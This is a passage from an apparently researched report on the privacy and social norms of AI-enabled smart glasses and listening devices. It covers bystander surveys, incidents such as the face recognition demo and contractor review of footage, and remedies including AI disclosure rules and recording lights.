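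*Don't look at me that way!* (2015), by Marion Koelle, Matthias Kranz and Andreas Möller, compared attitudes to smart glasses and phones in everyday situations. The 38 participants in its main study judged some uses much more favorably than others, and were generally less comfortable with glasses than with phones used for the same purpose. For *The AT Effect* (2016), Halley Profita and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people online about head-mounted displays and found that people considered wearing one more acceptable if it helped someone with a disability.

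Much of this has held up. French respondents still consider glasses riskier than phones, Bruna still finds that place and purpose matter, and people still want to be told. People also still want to be asked for permission, even though the hardware has changed completely, so this wish probably wasn't just a reaction to Google's odd-looking frame.

The assumption that bystanders could recognise the device is less reliable now that smart glasses look like sunglasses. Glass had a visible prism over one eye, so people could avoid or tease its wearer, which may have done more to limit filming than any rule. Interest in owning a pair also seems much higher than the 10% of 2013, though the French and German surveys asked different questions in different countries. Denning's participants partly attributed unease to the device's novelty. If they were right, some of the present unease will fade as the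 glasses become common.

### Disabled wearers

Profita's result depends on the onlooker knowing about the disability, which people can infer from a white cane but not from a pair of Ray-Bans.

For some disabled people, the glasses do things that a phone can't. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) quotes Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer with severe muscular dystrophy who cannot pick up a phone. He makes calls, sends messages and takes photographs by speaking to his glasses. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, says most of his customers for the glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer, who can barely read, uses them to read him labels and the small print on medicine packets. A former podiatrist in Bruna's study also singled out spoken descriptions of the surroundings as useful to people with visual disabilities.

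Brassington wrote to the Guardian in August 2026, after a week of British newspapers calling smart glasses "pervert glasses". He said his patients had begun to worry that strangers would think the worst of them. Several British pub, restaurant and theatre companies restricted the glasses that month. In October, the Royal National Institute of Blind People and the charity Guide Dogs warned that bans could exclude people who depend on the glasses, and asked venues to allow them as a reasonable adjustment for disability.

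This testimony from an optician, a wearer and two charities shows that the benefit and the fear exist, but not how many disabled wearers have had a stranger confront them. The French survey is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, since 78% agreed that the glasses can help people with visual or hearing disabilities, more than saw a privacy problem.

Hughes suggests that rules should separate recording from the many functions that involve no recording. A pub could easily write such a rule, but a customer at the next table who sees a man in smart glasses looking in her direction can't tell whether he is recording. He can explain that he is blind and that the glasses are reading him the menu, but then he has to disclose his disability to a stranger to eat lunch, which sighted customers never have to do. Wearers without disabilities feel some of this strain too. Biéri describes a 2024 study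 by Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues in which people who wore camera glasses found it burdensome to keep avoiding intrusions on passers-by.

### Speakers, meeting recorders and pendants

Smart glasses also have microphones. The EDPB warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that some of these microphones can record background conversations in which the wearer takes no part. However, most research on how listening devices affect other people concerns smart speakers.

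A smart speaker normally waits for a spoken cue such as "Alexa" and then sends what follows to the company's servers, but it can mistake other speech for the cue. Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019) and found that almost half did not know the company kept their recordings permanently. The owners were more protective of recordings of guests and children than of their own.

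Guests know less about the connected devices in a home than the owners do. For *You Just Can't Know About Everything* (2020), Karola Marky and colleagues interviewed 21 young adults about visiting homes with such devices. The visitors wanted much the same privacy as owners, but they had no good way to judge what a device collected or to make their wishes known. They relied on how well they knew the host, which is a sensible way to judge whether the host will repeat what they say but a poor way to predict what a company will do with a recording.

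Camille Cobb and colleagues held focus groups and surveyed 386 Americans about tensions between device owners and their guests in *I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021). Many participants imagined that owners and guests could settle the matter by talking. The title, a participant's phrase, captures the guest's difficulty, because the owner decides whether the objection is good enough. But some visitors keep quiet simply because they don't much mind. In the survey, people who disliked the thought of having these devices at home were less concerned about encountering them in homes where they worked.

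At work, people may mind being recorded but have little choice. For a 2021 study of communication during the pandemic, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 220 people about remote meetings. Most could not freely choose which software to use or whether to turn on their camera and microphone. An employee who sees a notice that her manager is recording can leave the call, but she would miss the meeting and have to explain why. Some newer transcription programs capture the sound from one participant's computer, so the others may see no notice.

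Recording pendants raise the same problem outside the office. They hang from the neck or clip to a shirt, and some transcribe everything their owner hears and summarise it at the end of the day. A regular visitor can learn to expect a smart speaker that stays on one kitchen shelf, but a pendant goes with its owner to the pub, the doctor's waiting room and other people's kitchens. Friends of a pendant wearer probably know even less about what the device stores, but this is a guess because the speaker studies are too old to cover pendants.

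### Does politeness keep people quiet?

Civil inattention gives people a reason not to study a stranger's glasses, and concern for face gives them a reason not to accuse anyone. The evidence supports parts of the argument that these manners keep people from objecting to recording.

People tell pollsters that they mind these devices, but they seldom speak up about other offences in public, such as the littering in Bern. They also overestimate how bold they will be. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interviewer asking them sexually harassing questions, and 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged real interviews with the same questions, every woman answered all of them. The women in the real interviews were more often afraid than angry, so they may have complied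 more out of fear, or because they wanted the job, than out of good manners.

Observations of people being filmed by worn cameras are harder to interpret. A French journalist watching Google Glass footage in 2013 remarked that passers-by did not react, though some looked puzzled by the frame. They may not have known what it was. The University of Sydney (2026) has reported early findings from covertly filmed encounters, often with women, in which many of the people filmed looked uneasy or tried to get away. Because the camera was hidden, they were reacting to an unwelcome conversation, so these videos can't show how people respond to a camera they have noticed.

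Regulators make a related claim. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, wants wearers to tell people when they are recording. He argues in LiveNews.co.nz's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026) that covert filming makes it harder to object. That is surely true, but the obstacle he describes is that people don't know they are being filmed. The EDPB expects that people who feel watched may become less spontaneous and conform more. This is also a prediction, and it concerns how people behave when they suspect they are being watched rather than why they don't complain.

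The role of politeness remains conjecture, but there is good reason to expect it to matter more with glasses than with phones. When a woman objects to a raised phone, both people can see what she is objecting to. If she objects to a man's glasses, she may be accusing him of secretly filming her when he only wears them to see. If she is wrong, she has insulted him in front of other people, and if she is right, he can deny it. Embarrassment at a possible mistake could therefore stop her from objecting, even if she would readily confront a stranger with a phone.

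Researchers could test whether people keep quiet when they object to being recorded. They could tell participants in a waiting room that someone's glasses were recording, and give only half of them a private way to object, such as a button on a tablet. If many more people pressed the button than spoke up, the difference would measure how much having to speak up deters people from objecting. Researchers could also remove any doubt for some participants about whether the glasses were on, which would show how much of that reluctance comes from the fear of making a false accusation. Participants who have the button but don't press it probably don't mind being recorded.

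### Disliking the glasses and doing something about it

The 91% figure may overstate how much people care, because answering yes to "would you want to be told?" in a survey takes no courage and offends nobody. The 86% who said that undisclosed filming would bother them were judging something they might never have discovered, as were the readers of the story about the housekeeper robot.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how little of this dislike a wearer might hear about. Suppose he films 100 people on a train and 20 notice. If 86% of those 20 mind, that is 17 people, and if one in ten of them says something, as in Bern, he hears one or two complaints. He might reasonably conclude that hardly anyone objects. If all 100 noticed, he would hear roughly nine complaints, and 77 people who minded would still say nothing.

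People can also act without confronting anyone, for example by signing the petition for an Austrian ban, which had more than 31,000 signatures by December 2026, according to APA-OTS. If 69% of Austrians aged 16 and over feel uneasy around the glasses, that is more than five million people, and well under 1% of them had signed. Most had probably never heard of the petition, but the low share still suggests that the unease, though widespread, is not very urgent for most people.

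Buying decisions are no better as a measure of concern for bystanders. When the French survey asked people who didn't want the glasses why, 65% said they had no use for them, 49% said the glasses cost too much, and 22% said their own data would not be safe. The survey's list of reasons did not include other people's privacy.

Public disapproval may still influence wearers indirectly. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, July 2026) reported that online criticism was affecting how people wore the glasses and whether they wore them at all. This criticism reaches wearers without bystanders having to speak to a stranger. It also reaches people who use the glasses to read medicine labels, and they may be quicker to leave them at home than people who film strangers for an audience.

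## Incident reports and court cases involving wearable AI

Most people who told pollsters that smart glasses worried them were imagining what a wearer might do, but by the end of 2026 there were documented cases. Two students had greeted strangers by name, contractors in Kenya said they had watched people undress, and a witness in the English High Court had given answers that someone else was feeding him. A judge made findings only in the witness's case. The rest of the evidence is a video, computer code, workers' testimony and a lawsuit that Meta is contesting.

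### Greeting a stranger by name

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video of their project I-XRAY. 404 Media first reported the story in *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, and Henkel and Kremer (2024) interviewed the pair for the student newspaper in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* In one scene of the video, Ardayfio walks up to a woman at the Harvard subway station, greets her by name and says he thinks they met through a local foundation. She says "Oh, yeah" and gets up from her seat with a smile.

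Ardayfio had never met the woman. He was wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and the students' software had matched her face to pictures online, found her name and looked up her details in public databases.

Ardayfio pretended to recognize the woman, although strangers normally take care not to show recognition. She may have believed him, or she may have had no memory of him but been too polite to say so, since telling people you have forgotten them is mildly insulting. Her reaction is normally safe, because someone who knows a woman's name and where she has volunteered has nearly always met her or knows somebody who has.

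The wearer gained her attention, and the students gained more than 20 million views. Meta had supplied only the camera.

The video shows that this was possible in 2024 with four days of programming and glasses that cost a few hundred dollars. But the students chose which encounters to include, so viewers can't tell how many people were suspicious or how often the software picked the wrong name.

Nguyen and Ardayfio called the project an awareness campaign. They did not release their code, and they published instructions for opting out of face search services. Ardayfio told Henkel and Kremer that the people who now know about the technology outnumber those who would misuse it by several orders of magnitude. But if 20 million people learned of it and one in a thousand misused it, there would still be 20,000 misusers, each able to identify many strangers. The benefit also depends on people opting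 out, and nobody has reported how many did.

### Face recognition code in Meta's app

The students had to assemble their system from separate services, but in June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put its own face recognition code into Meta AI, the phone app that works with its glasses. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that Meta had built much of the system, which it called NameTag, into the app by January, and that on June 5, the day after WIRED published its findings, Meta released an update that removed nearly all of the code.

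The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, independently checked the app by reading its code. It found that the system would turn each face the glasses captured into a series of 2,048 numbers and compare those numbers with the faces in the user's own database. Customers could not switch the feature on, but the code worked at least in part. After another researcher added a face to the database by hand, the glasses detected that person when they came into view.

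Before the story appeared, Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company couldn't say how the system would work because "the feature does not exist." He later called it "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision. The first statement is defensible only in the sense that no customer could use the feature. Meta did not tell WIRED whether it had planned the removal before the story. According to EFF, Meta also did not say what had happened to any data from internal tests.

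WIRED's figure of more than 50 million counts phones with the app installed. Judging by Meta's sales of glasses, most of those phones were probably not paired with any. NameTag is not known to have harmed any bystander, but the code is evidence of what Meta was preparing.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has since made a reasonable case for facial recognition in the company's glasses. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports his claim that blind users ask above all to know who is in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries want to be reminded whom they are talking to. Recognising friends would mostly give these wearers information that sighted people with good memories already have. Bosworth also said the aim was to recognise people the wearer knows, not to build a central database of faces.

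In the code that WIRED described, the app would also have cropped the faces it failed to recognise and stored them on the phone for later processing. A blind man who wants to know whether his sister has arrived at a café doesn't need the app to store everyone else's face. People can lose their anonymity without a central database, because a wearer who stores a stranger's face on Monday could recognise her on Thursday, even without learning her name.

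Meta also seems to have expected objections. In February, The New York Times reported an internal memo that proposed launching the feature while civil society groups were busy with other concerns. If so, any harm to bystanders would be what Goffman calls an incidental offence, not a gaffe, because Meta foresaw it. Meta has not abandoned the idea. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent published in August for a system that would recognise the guests at a dinner party and edit clips of the evening into a highlight reel. Meta may never sell this system, since companies patent many things they don't release.

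### Contractors who saw the footage

People at home usually know who can see them. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that this might not hold in homes with Meta's glasses. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* summarises their findings. When a wearer uses the AI assistant, the glasses may send images to Meta. Workers in Nairobi at the outsourcing company Sama labelled objects in some of these images so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what the glasses see.

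Several workers told the newspapers that they had seen people naked, having sex or handling bank cards. Business Standard (2026) quotes one of them as saying of the wearers, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses* suggests that the intimate images may have been taken by accident. The glasses can take a picture when they falsely detect "Hey Meta", and an update that made the assistant easier to use also made false detections much more likely. If so, the wearer gained nothing from the images, and only Meta got something it could use. Often, neither the wearer nor the person in the picture knew that others were seeing it.

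Reports differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune (2026) says the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder says users can't turn the processing off. They may be describing different settings. Neither setting gives a wearer's partner or guests a choice.

Buyers of the glasses sued Meta and Luxottica of America in a federal court in California on March 4, according to *Smart glasses and privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. By March 26, the *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026) listed 19 plaintiffs. They argued that Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy" without adequately disclosing that people would review recordings.

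A bystander can't easily make that argument, because the slogan never led her to buy anything. On August 31 the plaintiffs amended the complaint again to add people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Hong (2026), in *Feeding the beast*, quotes the complaint's central claim, that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not consented to storage, AI training and inspection by workers overseas. This is close to Nissenbaum's account of privacy. The bystander has agreed to let information flow to the person in front of her, and the plaintiffs say that Meta created another flow.

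The complaint also asserts that no bystander anywhere had an opportunity to consent (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*). That is probably too broad, since some bystanders live with the wearer and may know how the glasses work. Meta told Fortune that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them.

| Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People review some of what the assistant captures | Meta's terms allow it |
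| Reviewers saw nudity, sex and bank cards | Several workers told journalists so |
| Meta hid faces before the review | Meta says it filters the data first, but some workers said they saw identifiable faces |
| Meta misled buyers about privacy | Allegation, which Meta disputes |
| Meta violated bystanders' privacy | Allegation, on behalf of a class that lawyers have only proposed |

Meta's statement about filtering comes from WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds*, and the description of the class comes from Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. The workers' testimony is fairly strong because several people gave similar accounts of their own jobs, but it would be hard for outsiders to confirm because Sama barred personal devices from the office.

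Most bystanders who want to join the suit also have no way of knowing that a reviewer in Nairobi saw them, so the people with the best claims may be the least likely to make one.

### A witness who was not speaking for himself

Courts rely on witnesses to give their own answers. In January 2026 Laimonas Jakstys, a businessman who wanted to be reinstated as a director of the company Oneta, gave evidence in the High Court in London through a Lithuanian interpreter. Legal Futures' *High Court*, the first report of the case, quotes the judgment at length.

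Jakstys wore smart glasses while testifying and often paused before answering. After several questions, the opposing barrister, Sarah Walker, told the judge that she could hear interference coming from around him and asked if he could take off his glasses. The interpreter sitting beside him had also heard it. A few questions after he removed the glasses, a voice began to speak from the phone in his jacket.

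The witness in UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta denied that anyone had been helping him. He said repeated calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra" had been to a taxi driver, and he thought ChatGPT had produced the voice. Two days after finishing his evidence, he reported being robbed of his phones. Judge Raquel Agnello believed none of the explanations. She found that someone had coached him through the glasses, though she did not need to decide who, and rejected his evidence "in its entirety". HSF Kramer's *Witness coaching* (2026) presents the case as a reminder that English law forbids coaching witnesses.

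This is the best established of the four incidents, because a judge saw part of it happen, heard the witness's explanation and gave reasons for disbelieving it. She rejected his evidence partly because of the coaching, but she also found that other people had written his witness statements, including some in English, which he said he could not read.

In this case, the wearer stood to gain and the maker of the glasses had no part in it. As far as the judge found, AI was not involved either, and the glasses served as a headset for a human voice. The barrister Saara Idelbi, quoted in Legal Futures, expects the next coach to be an AI and says there are many stories of people without lawyers already consulting voice assistants in court. Such stories are weak evidence, but with an AI coach, a dishonest witness would no longer need an accomplice.

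The courtroom also had protections that a railway carriage lacks. Walker's job was to doubt the witness, so she had little reason to worry about insulting him, and she could raise her suspicion with a judge who could order him to take the glasses off. Even so, she asked only after hearing a noise, when he had already answered several questions.

### Why these cases can't be counted

Each case shows that a problem can occur, but not how often it does. If one witness is caught being coached, there may be no others, or there may be hundreds whom nobody caught. To estimate how common these problems are, researchers would need to know how many people wear the glasses in courtrooms, or how many images reviewers see in a month, and what share of these involve the same problem.

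News coverage isn't a fair sample either, because it overrepresents people who want an audience, such as Nguyen and Ardayfio, and underrepresents people who don't, such as stalkers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 wearers use face recognition on strangers. Ten do it to warn the public, and all of them post a video. The other 990 do it for private reasons, and three get caught. A newspaper reader would hear of 13 cases and might conclude that most people who do this are campaigners, although 99% are not.

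Press attention can also make one event look like several. The OECD's *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* (2024) lists I-XRAY in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, with a partly AI-generated description. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026) cites the same demonstration as proof that people have already used Meta's technology to invade privacy in public. Mangalam's *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (2026) reports that in October two US senators cited incidents when they accused the company of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of users and bystanders. This is legitimate advocacy, but counting mentions would greatly overestimate the number of events.

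Reporters are more interested in Meta than in a firm that sells cheap, unbranded glasses. That may explain why Meta appears in most of the well-known cases, though its large market share would also explain this.

People who know of incidents may have reasons to keep quiet. Less than two months after the Swedish investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which then issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Whatever the reason, workers at other labelling companies could easily conclude that talking to journalists is risky. Meta could probably supply the missing figure for contractor review, because the reviewers' job was to label what the images contained.

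### Courts, cinemas and exam rooms

Courts could mostly rely on existing rules to deal with wearable recording devices. England has banned photography in court since 1925 and unauthorised sound recording since 1981. In February 2026, CBS News reported that a Los Angeles judge had rebuked members of Mark Zuckerberg's team for wearing Meta's glasses to a trial where he was testifying, and had warned that anyone who had recorded could be held in contempt of court.

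Cinemas objected early to Google Glass, mainly because of piracy. In January 2014, staff at a cinema in Columbus, Ohio, reported a man wearing Glass with prescription lenses. Federal agents took him out of the film, questioned him and found that he had recorded nothing. A train passenger might fear putting an innocent wearer through the same experience by reporting them.

Schools and universities worry most about exams, which, like courts, depend on people giving their own answers. British exam boards forbid candidates to have any web-enabled source of information with them. In 2024, Japanese police said that an applicant to Waseda University had photographed exam questions with smart glasses and posted them online to ask strangers for answers. Anyone who replied was doing a small favor of the kind people usually do without asking why.

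Courts and exam boards restrict smart glasses to keep answers honest, and cinemas restrict them to protect films. The pubs and restaurants that restricted them in August 2026 did so more for ordinary courtesy, since their customers want to talk and eat without a camera pointed at them. In *Eyes wide open*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood advises employers that a blanket ban at work could amount to disability discrimination in some countries, because some disabled people rely on the glasses. The firm also doubts that companies can safely allow uncontrolled use.

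The list of bans is a poor guide to where the norms matter most, because the places on it all have an entrance and someone with the authority to turn people away. The woman at the Harvard station was in a public place where nobody checks glasses. Many of the people the Kenyan workers described were at home, where the person wearing the glasses may also have set the rules.

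## Tests of remedies: disclosure, warning signals and norm training

A pub can ban smart glasses, but nobody controls entry to a pavement or a phone line, so any protection there has to be built into the machine. Developers can make a machine disclose what it is, make it signal when it is recording, or train it to follow the norms that people follow. Disclosure changes how people behave, but it can make them as wary of fair machines as of unfair ones. In a laboratory test of laptop cameras, fewer than half of participants noticed the recording light. In a November 2026 test of learning unfamiliar norms, the best AI model succeeded a little more than half the time.

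### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

A program isn't held back by the limited time and embarrassment that keep people from asking too much of others, and someone it contacts by text or phone may not be able to tell that it is a program. Disclosing that it is one lets people decide how much courtesy to offer, though it doesn't replace those limits.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested how such a notice affects cooperation. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always gains more in a given round by defecting, but two players who cooperate both do better than two who defect. About half of the participants played against another person,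 and the rest against S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or an algorithm and misled the others, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

People cooperated with the algorithm 46% of the time and with humans 41% of the time. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, or roughly five choices in a 50-round game. This belief made no clear difference in the first round. From the second round on, people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot, even when it had just cooperated with them. A bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a real human did, but this advantage disappeared when it disclosed that it was a bot. The researchers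 told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice had no effect.

The algorithm played fairly, and people who cooperated more with it also earned more, so those who held back mostly hurt themselves. The same caution would have protected them from a bot that took advantage of them. People learned from the notice only that their partner was a bot, which did not help them judge whether it deserved cooperation.

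The result is some evidence against the idea that people are automatically courteous to machines, since the label alone changed how they behaved. But the players made their choices on a website, with no face or voice to respond to.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, found a much larger effect. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable. The fall was smaller when the bot disclosed this later in the call, which gives a company a reason to delay disclosure. Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma, a customer who hangs up on a sales call may lose nothing.

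More recent work suggests that a notice has less effect on whether an argument persuades people. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policy questions. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them significantly less persuasive, although nearly everyone believed the label. Cheng and colleagues found the same for the advice about quarrels. Disclosure may therefore help people decide whether to give a machine their time, but do little to reduce the machine's influence on those who keep listening.

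### What Article 50 requires

The EU has made disclosure a legal duty. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI. The notice has to be clear and come no later than the first interaction, so a sales bot can't save it for the end of the call. Article 50 also has rules on other uses:

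- Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions, or to sort people into categories by their bodies or faces, must tell those exposed to it.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must say that the content is artificial. A similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

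Under the Act, adopted in 2024, these duties begin to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market, but only for marking their output. The proposal did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The main duty to inform users has an exception for cases where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This makes sense for a delivery robot, since pedestrians can already see that it is a robot. But it also shows that disclosure can do little about many of the norm gaps in public places. The passengers in the path of an airport cleaning robot knew that it was a machine, and someone who stays in a chat because a companion app has "one more thing to say" usually knows it is an app. When a stranger's glasses film a passenger, she isn't interacting with an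 AI system at all, so the duty hardly applies to her.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might sometimes prefer not to know they are dealing with a machine, if that made cooperation easier. A machine can't ask each person for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it isn't. People would have to agree on a general policy beforehand, and the EU has in effect chosen disclosure.

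### How many people notice a recording light

A recording light is meant to show people whether a camera is running. It helps only if a bystander notices it, understands it and can act on it.

The most useful measurements come from research on laptop webcams. In *Somebody’s Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues had 98 people do laboratory tasks without telling them the study was about webcams. While they read, wrote, played a game or watched a video on the laptop, its camera recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens. The camera recorded again while they filled in a paper test on the desk in front of the laptop.

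Afterwards, when the researchers asked if anything unexpected had happened during the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam. When shown a list of possible events, 45% ticked the light. The recordings showed that 49% had looked at the camera. For the paper test, nobody mentioned the light unprompted and only 5% ticked it on the list. In a follow-up experiment, participants noticed a symbol that filled the screen much more often.

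The table applies these rates to a room of 20 people, assuming that each has the same chance of noticing.

| Signal, and what people are doing | Share who notice | Notice, out of 20 | Miss it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small light, working on the laptop | 45% | 9 | 11 |
| Small light, working on paper | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Full-screen symbol, working on the laptop | 93% | 19 | 1 |
| Full-screen symbol, working on paper | 59% | 12 | 8 |

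Some people who notice the light may not understand it. Of the 44 people who ticked that they had noticed the light during the computer task, 20 did not also tick that the webcam had recorded them. If none of those 20 understood the light, about four of the nine people who noticed it in the first row would not know what it meant, leaving five people informed and 15 uninformed. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some participants may have understood the light but ticked only one answer. One informed person could also warn the other 19 if she was willing to speak up.

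### From laptops to glasses

The camera light on a laptop sits just above the screen its user is looking at, while the light on smart glasses is on somebody else's face and may be several metres away. Civil inattention also gives strangers a reason to look elsewhere. But in conversation people look at each other's faces for minutes at a time, so a friend across the table might notice the light more often than the laptop users did. Researchers have not yet measured how often people notice the light on smart glasses in everyday settings, though several findings suggest that strangers rarely do.

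According to Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*, the New York Times reporter Brian X. Chen took 200 photos and videos with Meta's glasses on trains and trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him, and he pointed out that staring at a stranger's glasses would be rude. This is one man's impression, and some people may have noticed and kept quiet.

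For *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), researchers showed people a video, filmed from a passer-by's viewpoint, of someone wearing a camera. Only 14 of 90 people (16%) agreed that a camera built into glasses was easy to notice, compared with 78 of 90 (87%) for a GoPro. These figures are for noticing the camera itself, not a light. People in the glasses group also said they would feel slightly more uncomfortable about being recorded than those in the GoPro group did.

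A warning light can work when it is conspicuous. Snap's camera glasses had a ring of lights that came on during recording, and wearers interviewed for *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) said that people noticed it and often asked what it meant. Those who asked evidently didn't know that the lights meant recording, but their questions gave wearers a chance to explain.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and tested the recording light. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the commissioner's September 10 report, the light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and was useful only to people who were close to the wearer and looking straight at the frame. The second generation's light is somewhat easier to see during video recording because it flashes with more contrast than the first's.

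Wearers don't have much faith in the light either. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China, 232 as current or potential wearers and 293 as bystanders. Only 35% of the wearers and 41% of the bystanders considered recording lights sufficient. The usual complaints were that the lights are too small, hard to see in bright surroundings, easy to cover, and meaningless to people who don't know the device. Among bystanders, 72% favoured adding a sound, as did 59% of wearers. Most participants had a degree and nearly all knew of a Chinese brand of smart glasses, so a typical crowd might understand the lights less well.

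A shutter over the lens might reassure people more than an indicator light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes an earlier study by Marion Koelle and colleagues, in which participants strongly preferred physical shutters to lights. A closed shutter shows that the camera can't see anything, whereas an unlit light may mean that the camera is off, that someone has covered the light, or that the glasses are using the camera for something their maker doesn't signal.

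### What the regulators want from makers

On October 13, 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted a statement on who has to inform bystanders. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that duty falls on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A wearer who shares a video only with family or friends is exempt, because the law doesn't cover purely personal activities. The exemption doesn't apply if the wearer posts the video publicly or films for work.

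The company behind the glasses can't use the wearer's exemption. If its AI answers a wearer's question by analysing a picture with other people in it, the company may be a controller itself. If so, it must meet its own obligations to those people without relying on the wearer to do it. Otherwise, a company could hand its duty to a wearer whom the law exempts, and nobody would owe the bystander an explanation.

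The Board calls these preliminary reflections, and the statement leaves a practical problem because the company has no contact with the people in the picture. In the EDPB's announcement, chair Anu Talus suggested bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs, and said the warnings should be reliable and hard to ignore. According to Biéri, Luxembourg's regulator doesn't think a light alone can satisfy the GDPR, because people should also learn what will happen to their data.

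Hamburg's commissioner puts more responsibility on wearers. The commissioner considers a commuter whose glasses analyse strangers on a train more like the operator of a body camera than a grandparent filming a birthday party. A wearer who has left AI training switched on shares responsibility with Meta for the strangers' data. To get valid consent, the wearer would have to tell people before recording, for instance aloud. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that the glasses give too little notice for informed consent. The commissioner accepts, however, that a blind wearer's need for help could sometimes outweigh a bystander's objection.

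Hamburg's position and the Board's are compatible because the wearer and the company can both have duties. A wearer can speak to the person in front of them, which Meta can't do, while only Meta can decide how bright the light is or what happens to the images.

### What Meta and Google have changed

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes the company's safeguards. The light on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses blinks and is 2 millimetres across, compared with 0.9 millimetres on the earlier model. If someone covers the light, the camera is supposed to stop working.

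Meta's glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover it, although Meta's paper claimed that covering the light during a recording would disable capture. *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026) reported on August 27 that Meta was releasing a correction. *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* (Moon, 2026) reported that seven weeks earlier the company had responded to public concern by promising to disable the camera if anyone tampered with the light. The Hamburg investigators also found stickers and paints that hid the light from bystanders but let enough daylight reach the sensor to fool it, which checking the same sensor more often wouldn't prevent.

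The light on the second-generation glasses also stays off when the wearer uses the camera to ask the AI a question. Meta says it protects people in these pictures in other ways, such as removing key identifying information. It reasons that bystanders care most about pictures that a wearer keeps and may share. But the workers in Nairobi were reviewing pictures taken for the AI, and a bystander who knew that might well want a signal for those too.

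Google's glasses, due to go on sale on December 10, 2026, have a tamper-resistant light as well. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report, says that when a wearer asks Google's AI about their surroundings, the glasses remove nearby people's faces from the image before sending it. They don't remove faces from photos and videos that the wearer saves. Google also says it won't use camera data to train its models or target advertising, and has no plans for facial recognition.

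Unlike a warning, automatic face removal protects people who notice nothing. But bystanders have to trust the company that it works. An independent laboratory could check this by sending test images through the glasses and counting the faces that remain, much as the Hamburg investigators checked the light.

### Warnings that leave the work to bystanders

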